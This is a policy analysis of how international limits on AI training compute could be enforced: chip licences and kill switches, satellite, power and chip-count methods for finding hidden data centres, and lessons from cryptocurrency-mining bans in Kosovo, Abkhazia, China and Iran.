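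The parties decide who signs the rules, from the owner alone to a group of governments. The processor might, for example, require a signed update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. Or an expired licence could leave the chip with a "baseline ruleset" that still allows small clusters or approved models. But the processor cannot detect the user's purpose, because a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

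This hardware could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work, counting from the day a manufacturer starts. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version of this mechanism in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The most likely place for it is the network card, which a server uses to exchange data with other servers. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes the enforcement designs as largely policy proposals that give chip engineers little to build from.

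### How much computing remains after a refusal

An owner who stops cooperating keeps whatever is left on the current licence. Take a site with 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training uses perhaps 40% of that peak, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A 30-day licence therefore leaves enough time for a training run at the EU's threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit about a tenth as high, at 10²⁴ FLOP. To stay below that limit, licences would have to last less than 2.9 days for this site and less than seven hours for a site with 100,000 such chips.

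These figures assume that the owner breaks with the enforcer just after a renewal, as any sensible violator would. They also count only the computing done after the break, which is all that expiry can limit. An owner who has spent months on a large training run under valid licences may need just a few more days to finish it, and can then copy the model to other machines.

If licences are short, a broken cable could shut down a lawful data centre. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes physical delivery. The files would fit on a memory stick. Renewing the licences for 10,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each takes 10 million signatures, which come to 640 megabytes at 64 bytes each, a common size. But the courier has to make a round trip, because the blocks' random numbers must go out before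 the signatures can come back. There is ample time for that with a 30-day licence, but a three-day licence makes it tight.

### Who holds the hardware

A commercial owner is the easiest opponent. Ansari expects these companies to look mostly for software mistakes, and signed firmware can in principle deal with most of those. Few companies would risk ruining their chips by opening them up, since 10,000 chips cost about $350 million at the price in the Earthmade order. Companies also want to keep their warranties and be able to buy the next generation of chips. A more likely trick is a false application, in which a respectable company requests licences for chips that somebody else uses.

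A criminal or armed group that seizes a data centre cares much less about being found out. It can force the staff to keep requesting licences, so the enforcer has to learn of the seizure some other way. Once the renewals stop, the group can use the chips for one more licence period, unless it can defeat the lock. Ansari thinks well-funded groups could carry out physical attacks on selected chips, but not on an industrial scale. Petrie accordingly set a security target of stopping a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips.

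A group that unlocked 100 H100s by hand would need more than nine months to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. It could still use the chips every day to run an already trained model, which may be all it wants.

A state laboratory has specialised equipment and expert staff, and it doesn't have to avoid the police. Physical attacks have already defeated some of the protections in current processors. Even so, Ansari argues that working on chips one at a time is impractical for a state that wants thousands. If each chip took a day and the laboratory had ten workbenches, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 1,000 days, and many would be outdated by the end.

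Such a state would gain far more from a flaw that every chip shares, or from a weakness that its agents had planted during design or manufacturing. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. This might catch a planted circuit, but not an accidental flaw in the design itself. An off-switch would probably delay a determined state, but no one can know for how long until independent teams have attacked a real one.

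### Broken seals and chips that disable themselves

Designers can protect the lock in two ways. With tamper evidence, opening or altering the hardware leaves a lasting sign, such as a broken seal. With tamper response, the hardware reacts automatically. In the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues describe, sensors would trigger deletion of the chip's secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

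Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. A state that attacked its own chips would leave traces for inspectors to find, and the fear of discovery would deter it. This is reasonable for a state that admits inspectors and wants to look innocent, but it helps little where nobody may inspect, because nobody would see the broken seal. In China, the commerce ministry arranges each visit by American officials, so a chip's owner could at least expect some warning of an inspection.

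Petrie and Aarne similarly think tamper evidence is enough when the owner wants to hide the violation and the enforcer only needs to verify what the chips have done. If the owner is willing to break the rules openly, the chip has to become useless before the attack succeeds. Tamper response also works well with expiring licences. A chip that has lost its identity key can no longer sign a request, so the enforcer stops renewing its licence without having to know why.

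O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms matters in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure misfired once in 100 years on average, a site with 10,000 of them would lose about two chips a week, or some $3.5 million worth a year at the Earthmade price. Sealed enclosures also make cooling and repairs harder. Wiping only the keys would be cheaper if the maker could inspect the chip and install new ones, but it would leave a defiant owner with a working chip to experiment on.

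### Chips that are already out there

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. As far as anyone has shown publicly, none of them needs a regulator's permission to run. O'Gara and colleagues note that the number of these chips grows with every month of delay. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in controlling monitored sites depends partly on excluding older chips that lack built-in security. For those chips, they suggest measuring power and network traffic from outside, which someone has to be on site to set up.

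A firmware update could in theory add licences to chips already sold, but the owner would have to install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty and of easy approval for future purchases. Nvidia could also require it for official partner status, as it has done with Fleet Intelligence. A Malaysian operator that wants more chips would probably agree. The Chinese owner of a smuggled server has no warranty and can't lawfully buy more chips, so would have no good reason to install it.

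Fitting new parts to old chips has the same difficulty, since a technician must get into the server hall. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. That helps a treaty between willing states, but not enforcement where local opponents deny access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that uncontrolled chips will become a smaller share of the total as new ones spread. But this doesn't limit what a particular site can do, and one with 10,000 unlocked H100s can do 10²⁵ FLOP every month until the chips wear out.

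Making chips locally is a more lasting way to escape the locks. A lock on Nvidia's products doesn't affect a Huawei processor, and Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any agreement. Because the departure would be gradual, the other parties would have time to notice new factories and respond. Strict locks may speed up that departure. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own technology.

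### Wrongful shut-off and stolen keys

An off-switch can stop the wrong machine if a regulator's server fails, an official enters the wrong chip number, or a government withholds licences to win an unrelated trade dispute. Many customers share a large data centre, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown would interrupt all of them to stop one.

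Slowing the chip is gentler than disabling it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. A site with 10,000 H100s would then have the capacity of about 100, enough to keep a few essential services running but too little for a large training run. The baseline ruleset of Petrie and colleagues would help honest users more, because approved models could continue to run on the site. But a chip falls back on these rules when its owner has stopped accepting updates, so the enforcer may never be able to close a loophole in them.

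The signing key is the most valuable target in the system because a thief who copies it can issue unlimited licences to every chip that accepts it. In the off-switch design, the matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace it after a theft. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Firmware can be updated with a new key, but an owner who has a stolen one will not install the update. Destroying the key would also be dangerous, as it would permanently disable every chip that depends on it. Backups protect against this, but each one could also be stolen.

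Sharing control of the key reduces several of these risks. Suppose five governments hold one key each and a licence needs any three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys. If two governments lost their keys or refused to sign out of spite, the other three could keep the chips running, so it would take three refusals to shut anything down. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. One obvious gap is how to treat a government that doesn't answer.

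### Would anyone buy such a chip?

In August 2025 Nvidia's blog called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster", as quoted in *NVIDIA Reassures Customers*, a hardware forum post by erek. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that hackers could target a switch built for regulators. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act did not require one.

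Foreign governments object that Washington could turn off their data centres. Location checks alone had already alarmed Beijing. When Donald Trump allowed sales of the H200, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A chip that stops working without American permission would be much harder to sell in China.

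Petrie answers that the lock could open markets, because a government might permit sales it would otherwise ban. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case for countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States, where better control over each chip could make a general ban unnecessary. Like location checks, the lock appeals mainly to buyers who could not otherwise get Nvidia chips.

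Petrie and colleagues would also publish the design, so that buyers could look for hidden functions, and would let several governments approve the rules. How much this reassures a buyer depends on how many governments must sign each licence. If both the United States and China must sign, each can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If either signature is enough, each can license its own chips, and the lock binds neither country. If a majority of several governments must sign, no single rival can decide whether the chips run, but the United States and China would both have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

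A state could also bind itself for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues describe chips whose owner commits them to a set of rules for, say, a year and cannot withdraw before the year ends. Other states could check the commitment and make the same one in return. No foreign official would have the power to shut off the chips during that year, which removes much of the objection about sovereignty. However, the owner must consent at the start, so this approach can only bind a government that has agreed to it, even if that government later regrets the promise.

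## Can hidden computing sites be found without local help?

An enforcer that cannot lock or locate chips remotely has to know which buildings they are in. If the owner has not declared a site and the local authorities won't help look for it, the enforcer has to rely on evidence that outsiders can gather.

Whether outsiders can find a computing site depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they could detect most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts) if the owners made no effort to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. If the owners do hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023.

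### Whose consent each method needs

Satellites can photograph a site without local consent. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centres, analysts look particularly for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Low-resolution images are enough to show when builders clear the land. But analysts often get the exact address from a text source such as a building permit, which a hidden site may not have.

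Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but a host state can deny them access to its airspace. They also photograph only the outside of the building, so a site that looks ordinary from a satellite may still look ordinary from a drone.

Electricity records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from the outside. Data centres, like illegal cryptocurrency mines, draw a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night than during the day. But the enforcer needs the utility to hand over the records, and a host state that controls the utility can withhold or falsify them.

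Ground sensors pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors. They can help detect underground sites, but they have to be close by, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. In a hostile state, somebody would have to plant them secretly.

Intercepting network traffic may not require local consent, but a training run at a single site produces little to intercept because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. The owner can disguise the remaining downloads and updates as ordinary traffic, or disconnect the site.

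Builders, technicians and suppliers may know exactly where a site is, but they probably can't report it to an enforcer safely if the state protecting the site can imprison them or threaten their families.

### Reading a site from its cooling

Satellite images can reveal a lot about a large site in a country that does not cooperate. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia. It estimates how much heat the visible cooling units could remove, and from that how much computing equipment the buildings could power. The estimate for four buildings was 286 megawatts. It excluded a group of nearly identical buildings because they had far fewer cooling towers. Water vapour above a tower and blurred colours around the fans suggested that equipment was running.

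Cottier and Bye needed Huawei's documents and estimates of its chip sales to convert megawatts into a number of chips. They estimated the operating capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide even though this is one of China's largest AI data centres and its owner has published information about it. For a hidden site, analysts might have only the images.

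Large cooling equipment makes hidden computing sites visible, but it is worth buying only for sites above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely have such equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American data showing that 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with only 3% of smaller ones.

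Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about one megawatt. These chillers are long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A container with 100 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Because ordinary buildings use the same equipment, sharper photographs do not help much in identifying these sites.

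The evidence that analysts can spot sites above 10 megawatts comes from a small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Four misses are too few to tell how well it works on small sites, since a program that finds half of them would still have a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results don't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

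A perfect score on large sites also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged every building would get the same score. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. The cooling data better supports a detection limit of around 5 to 10 megawatts, because it explains why smaller sites look ordinary.

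An owner who knows what analysts look for can hide some of the signs. A cooling tower that would look odd beside a small building is normal at a large factory, so the owner could put the servers in a factory. A paper mill or smelter would also explain a constant electrical load. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt AI site could be passed off as a small mining site.

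The owner could also avoid the utility by generating power on site, but this creates other evidence. At a typical quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, generating 10 megawatts takes 60,000 litres a day, or about two tanker loads. Burying the site hides the building, but the site must still release its heat somewhere. Nobody has shown publicly how well a determined owner could use these methods to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

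### Counting chips instead of buildings

An enforcer can also start from the number of chips sold and work out who has them. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which attributes 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

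The totals are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates an error of one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so anyone searching for a million H100-equivalents could be looking for as few as 400,000 physical chips.

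Most of the remainder is probably not hidden. "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers buyers outside the main groups it tracks, such as smaller cloud companies. Some of the chips may also have been on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes three months. The four-million gap is almost as large as the untraced remainder.

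But the figure of 15.7 million "traced" chips is an uncertain estimate. Epoch AI divided estimated sales among companies using Nvidia's statements about its revenue, analysts' estimates and the companies' spending, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership data. It did not follow individual chips to their owners. For Google's own chips, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

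In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, their figure of 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million. A million is a reasonable guess at the size of the gap, but because a single bookkeeping mistake can be just as large, an enforcer couldn't treat it as a firm limit on what might be hidden.

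Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. A company could own a million chips, declare 990,000, and keep the other 10,000 in a building it has told nobody about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI had mapped more than 60 large sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed capacity.

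The amount without a known location has probably still grown. If 12 million is 27%, the world total is about 44 million, which leaves about 32 million without a known location, compared with about 17 million in the older data. This comparison is rough because some of the 12 million may be capacity still under construction. Epoch AI also concentrates on large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as saying that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

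As the world's AI computing capacity grows, an equally accurate inventory misses more of it. Capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An inventory that misses 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. After another year of growth at that rate, the same 1% would be 520,000.

Trade statistics can show that chips are going missing on a particular route. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch fits large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries can also record the same goods differently. The figures also don't show where in China the servers are, and either government could stop publishing them.

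Chip counts are therefore most useful for deciding how hard to search. They would be much more useful if manufacturers gave the enforcer the serial number and first destination of every new chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres. If no new chips could escape tracking, the enforcer would only have to search for old ones, which gradually wear out.

### Three hundred false leads

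Even an accurate search produces a lot of false leads when hidden sites are rare. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Suppose that an enforcer examines 30,000 candidate buildings, of which five are hidden AI sites. Its test finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent buildings:

30,000 × 0.01 = 300 false leads

The enforcer now has 304 buildings on its list, and only about one in 76 is a hidden site. At ten visits a month, checking them all would take two and a half years. The host may refuse any visit, and could reasonably complain that nearly all of them would disturb an innocent business.

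A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for small sites, because their cooling looks ordinary. And 30,000 candidates may be far too few, because an owner who wants to hide a data centre would not label it as one. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and a 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among them. With three million candidates, the same test would produce 30,000 false leads.

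A second test can greatly shorten the list. If a check of electricity records also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the satellite test's, only about three of the 300 false leads remain. In practice, the errors would overlap. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling equipment and a constant load, so both tests could flag it. If a fifth of the false leads were like that, about 60 would remain. If the utility refused to provide its records, the enforcer would still have all 300.

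### How small a site matters

The size of the sites an enforcer must find depends on the rule. The table below shows how long a site would take to reach three of the proposed limits on a training run, assuming its H100s run at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100s at the site | Cooling | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
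| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the enforcer mainly has to find sites with around 100,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s can break the rule in a month, with the same kind of chillers a supermarket uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets that lower limit and also calls for monitoring clusters above 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which no satellite could detect inside an office building.

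Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A training job that takes 10,000 H100s for a month today would, in three years, take 1,250 H100s or about 500 B200s for the same time. To prevent the same capability, a treaty would have to lower its limit by a factor of eight, and the enforcer would have to find a site that by then looked like many other commercial buildings.

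An owner can also divide a training run among several sites. In low-bandwidth training, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while and then shares its changes with the others, rather than exchanging data constantly as in ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run this way. They expect anyone breaking a treaty to try it, even if lawful developers continue to prefer a few large data centres.

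Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same total capacity as one with 10,000, but none of the ten needs cooling towers. But if each site has an independent 20% chance of discovery, the enforcer has an 89% chance of finding at least one. On average it would find only two, and the other eight could carry on. The sites must also exchange updates over an outside network, which would create more traffic to intercept than a single site would.

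### When one government controls several sources

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Satellite images are only a supplement. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, though much of the technology does not exist yet.

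The verification layers are meant for states that have signed an agreement but may secretly try to break it. A state that openly rejects the rules can shut down several layers at once by keeping monitoring devices out of its data centres, forbidding staff to give interviews and prosecuting whistleblowers. These layers rely on different evidence, so a technical flaw in one need not affect the others, but they all depend on the same government's permission.

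Consider five sources that could each expose a hidden site half of the time: satellite images, foreign intelligence, electricity records, interviews and whistleblowers. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss the site is about 3%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

If the host state blocks the last three of the five sources, the chance of missing the site rises to 25%. If the owner also hides the cooling equipment inside a large factory, only foreign intelligence is left, and the chance of missing the site rises to 50%. An enforcer that still assumed it had five independent sources would greatly overestimate its chance of finding the site.

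Some forms of obstruction are easier to notice than others. An enforcer knows it has lost a source when a government forbids interviews, but it can't tell whether employees are quiet because they are frightened or because they have nothing to report. Falsified electricity records are worse, because they can lead the enforcer to rule out a real site.

Whistleblowing also becomes less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people know about them. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of talking in a given year. With 200 insiders, the chance that at least one talks is 87%, but with 20 it is 18%. A state that threatens all the insiders lowers both figures. An enforcer can counter this by offering protection to people who have already left the country, though their information may be out of date.

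The sources of evidence are much closer to independent when only the chips' owner objects to the limits. A company that hides servers in Malaysia may control its own staff but not the utility, the customs service or the tax office. It would have to deceive each of them separately, and the Malaysian authorities could compare the three agencies' records and inspect the building.

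## What happened when governments banned cryptocurrency mining against local resistance?

Several governments have already searched homes, workshops and farms for cryptocurrency-mining computers that their owners wanted to keep running. TRT World's *Kosovo just banned crypto mining. Why?* explains that these machines verify transactions between users of a currency such as Bitcoin and earn their owners new coins by solving a mathematical puzzle. They solve it by guessing, so more machines and more electricity bring in more coins.

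A mining ban restricts how people use computing power, and governments have applied such bans to hundreds of thousands of machines. At one illegal site in Abkhazia, 49 machines drew about 162 kilowatts, according to the news agency Abkhazia-Inform (2026). Each drew 3.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as three H100s with their cooling. In all four cases below, the government wanted the restriction and owners and residents resisted it, so the cases show how a willing government copes with local opposition but not what happens when a host state rejects a rule.

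### Northern Kosovo

Kosovo's government banned mining on 4 January 2022, during an energy crisis. A power station had gone offline in December, and the country was importing more than 40% of its energy. Much of the mining was in the north, where four municipalities have Serb majorities and many residents reject the government's authority. People there had not paid for electricity since the war ended in 1999. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the government put the cost of this at about €12 million a year.

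The ban's legal basis was doubtful. The government could restrict electricity use, but no law covered mining, and a legal expert told Prishtina Insight that this was not enough to support a ban. A draft cryptocurrency law from October 2021 was still pending.

The police still acted quickly. In an early operation in the north, they seized 272 machines and arrested one person, according to AFP's *Kosovo seizes hundreds of cryptocurrency mining devices* (2022), and by 12 January they had seized nearly 430 machines across the country. The finance minister said the seized equipment could use €120,000 of electricity a month, Taylor reports on the news site Exit. That would be €1.4 million a year, or about an eighth of what the north's free electricity cost.

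Police could still raid the north a year later, but each raid led to a dispute with Serbia. In April 2023 they seized 174 machines in the municipality of Zubin Potok and 20 more two days later, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb majority north*. The first raid fell on Orthodox Good Friday. Serbia's office for Kosovo called that raid harassment of the Serbian people, according to Digital Money Box's *Police in Kosovo Seize Crypto Mining Rigs From Serbs*.

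Charging for electricity would have removed the main reason to mine in the north, but Pristina had no way to collect the money. Kosovo's grid operator said in November 2021 that it would stop supplying the north for free, but cutting off the supply would have punished every household there for mining by some of them. A United Nations (2022) report describes a compromise in which Kosovo would license Elektrosever, a subsidiary of Serbia's national energy company, to supply the four northern municipalities. In April 2023, according to Coinlive, Kosovo's economy minister was still accusing Serbia of obstructing the deal and said that unpaid bills encouraged illegal mining.

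Miners had no legal alternative to apply for. No reliable figures exist for how many machines the north had before the ban or has had since 2023, so the seizures cannot show whether mining declined.

### Abkhazia

Abkhazia is a Russian-backed territory that broke away from Georgia in the 1990s. It gets 40% of the output of a hydroelectric plant on the conflict line, which was enough until mining grew rapidly around 2020, according to JAMnews' *Russia provides Abkhazia with additional free electricity for February*. The authorities had temporarily banned mining and the import of mining machines in 2018. They also tried legalising mining, which JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* calls unsuccessful.

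Abkhaz officials have found more than 11,000 mining machines, a lot for such a small territory. By 2021 they had 6,000 in a warehouse and had closed nearly all the large mining farms, according to Digital Money Box's *Abkhazia Seizes 6,000 Mining Devices but Fails to Disrupt Crypto Mining*. They seized 3,284 more in 2023 after inspecting 1,141 addresses (AbkhazWorld's *Over 600 Crypto Mining Devices Seized in Abkhazia Since Start of 2024* (2024)). In 2024 they identified another 2,059, according to Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025).

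In November 2026 the power company, Chernomorenergo, calculated that nearly 13,000 mining machines were still running every day. The news site Caucasian Knot (2026) reports that inspectors could no longer find large farms because owners had moved the machines into private homes, which inspectors cannot enter without a court's permission. Customs officers announced two seizures that month, of nine and eleven machines. The raids had pushed mining into homes, and owners had apparently replaced machines about as fast as officials took them.

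The 13,000 may be too high, since Chernomorenergo has an interest in blaming miners for the failings of a neglected grid. If it is right, the machines use a large share of the territory's electricity:

13,000 machines × 3.3 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 376 million kilowatt-hours a year

Abkhazia consumes about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in total. Its yearly shortfall is 600 to 700 million kilowatt-hours, according to Interfax (2026), so mining would account for more than half of that shortfall.

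Higher prices do little to deter miners who bypass the meter. The 49 machines in the Abkhazia-Inform report ran on an industrial transformer illegally connected to the grid. Analysts cited by Caucasian Knot also blame corruption for the spread of mining. Officials once found 171 machines in a car repair shop near Chernomorenergo's building.

Only a general electricity shortage stopped the mining machines. In December 2024, low water forced Abkhazia's hydroelectric plant to close, and Russia did not send extra power. Consumers had electricity for two hours a day, according to the De Facto States Research Unit's *The 2025 presidential elections in Abkhazia*. Many Abkhaz saw this as punishment for rejecting an investment bill that Moscow wanted. The shortage was unrelated to the mining ban, but it also limited mining machines without generators to two hours a day.

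During the same crisis, one member of parliament shot another dead. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* cites eyewitnesses who said the two had been arguing over whether to ban all mining or allow it at small hydroelectric plants with their own supply. Benson (2024), in *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side*, written the day after the shooting, calls the motive unclear. The exemption would have let some miners continue legally without using the public grid, but an inspector would have had to check that they used only their own power.

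By January 2026, yearly electricity consumption had fallen by a fifth from 3 billion kilowatt-hours. Less mining may explain part of the drop, but blackouts also reduce consumption. The current ban on using and importing mining machines runs to the end of 2026.

### China

China mined more Bitcoin than any other country when it cracked down in mid-2021. The best-known figures on what followed come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. It measures each country's share of the hashrate, the number of guesses all Bitcoin machines make per second.

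China's recorded share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September, when the government extended its crackdown to a blanket ban, the country's recorded mining power rose to 30.47 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses), according to Forkast (2022). By January 2022 China had 21.1% of the world total, behind only the United States at 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

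A good machine at the time made about 100 trillion guesses a second, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the return:

30.47 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 305,000 machines

At 3.3 kilowatts each, the mining machines would have drawn about 1,000 megawatts. Nobody could have installed that many secretly in a month, so many of them had probably never stopped running.

The Cambridge method locates miners by their internet connections, which miners can route through a proxy server elsewhere. A machine in Sichuan that uses a foreign proxy counts towards the proxy country's share. The Cambridge researchers thought it probable that many Chinese miners did this just after the crackdown and later felt safe enough to use proxies inside China (South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*). If so, changes in proxy use help explain both the fall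 to zero and the later return. The 21.1% figure could also be too low, since some miners may have kept their foreign proxies.

The ban probably reduced mining, because China lost its lead and much of the world's new capacity was appearing elsewhere. But the data are not enough to measure the reduction, and this release ends in January 2022, so it does not cover later years. There is also no reliable national total of seized machines.

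China was the most favourable of the four cases for an enforcer because its police and power companies answer to the same government, but a large amount of mining survived by staying small and scattered. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that miners used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a connection comes from, and spread out their power use. The spreading suggests they expected the authorities to look for unusual electricity consumption. Miners had no legal way to continue in China, but they could ship their machines to a country that allowed mining.

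The timing checks proposed for AI chips would be harder to fool, since a proxy cannot speed up a distant chip's reply.

### Iran

Iran allows mining with a permit and punishes it without one. Tavanir, the state power company, estimates that consumers pay about a tenth of what their electricity costs to produce, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*. Miners who can secretly use electricity at the subsidised price therefore have little reason to get a permit, and applying for one would show the authorities where their machines are.

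Iran has seized far more machines than Kosovo or Abkhazia. Tavanir counted over 240,000 in the three years to March 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. In January 2026, the newspaper Kayhan (2026) reported that Tavanir had counted just over 22,000 in the Iranian year that began in March 2025, up from 19,500 the year before.

A member of parliament gave a very different figure in September 2026, saying that officials had found 267,000 machines in that one year (Mehr News Agency, 2026). He may have been quoting a running total, since 240,000 and 22,000 add up to 262,000, which is close to his figure.

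Estimates of how much electricity mining uses also vary. Parliament's research centre puts illegal and legal mining together at 930 to 1,200 megawatts, according to the state broadcaster IRIB (2026). A Tavanir official gave a figure of nearly 2,000 in July 2025, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025), and the member of parliament said 3,750. Officials under pressure over blackouts may find it convenient to blame miners. The head of Tehran province's power distributor put the number of active machines at about 427,000, using 1,400 megawatts, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. If he was right, the 22,000 machines that Tavanir found in ten months were about 5% of the total.

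Miners hide in places with free or cheap power, and Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* mentions mosques and schools. A parliamentary spokesman told Mehr that some property owners would rather fill a home with mining machines than rent it out. His colleague said many miners employed armed guards and illegal mining also used 14 million litres of diesel, though he did not say over what period. A power company's inspector will have difficulty dealing with such operators alone.

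The state may also be divided over enforcement. The National (2026) notes that Iran's rulers have often been said to use cryptocurrency to get around sanctions, which would give some officials a reason to leave certain miners alone. The number of protected sites is unknown.

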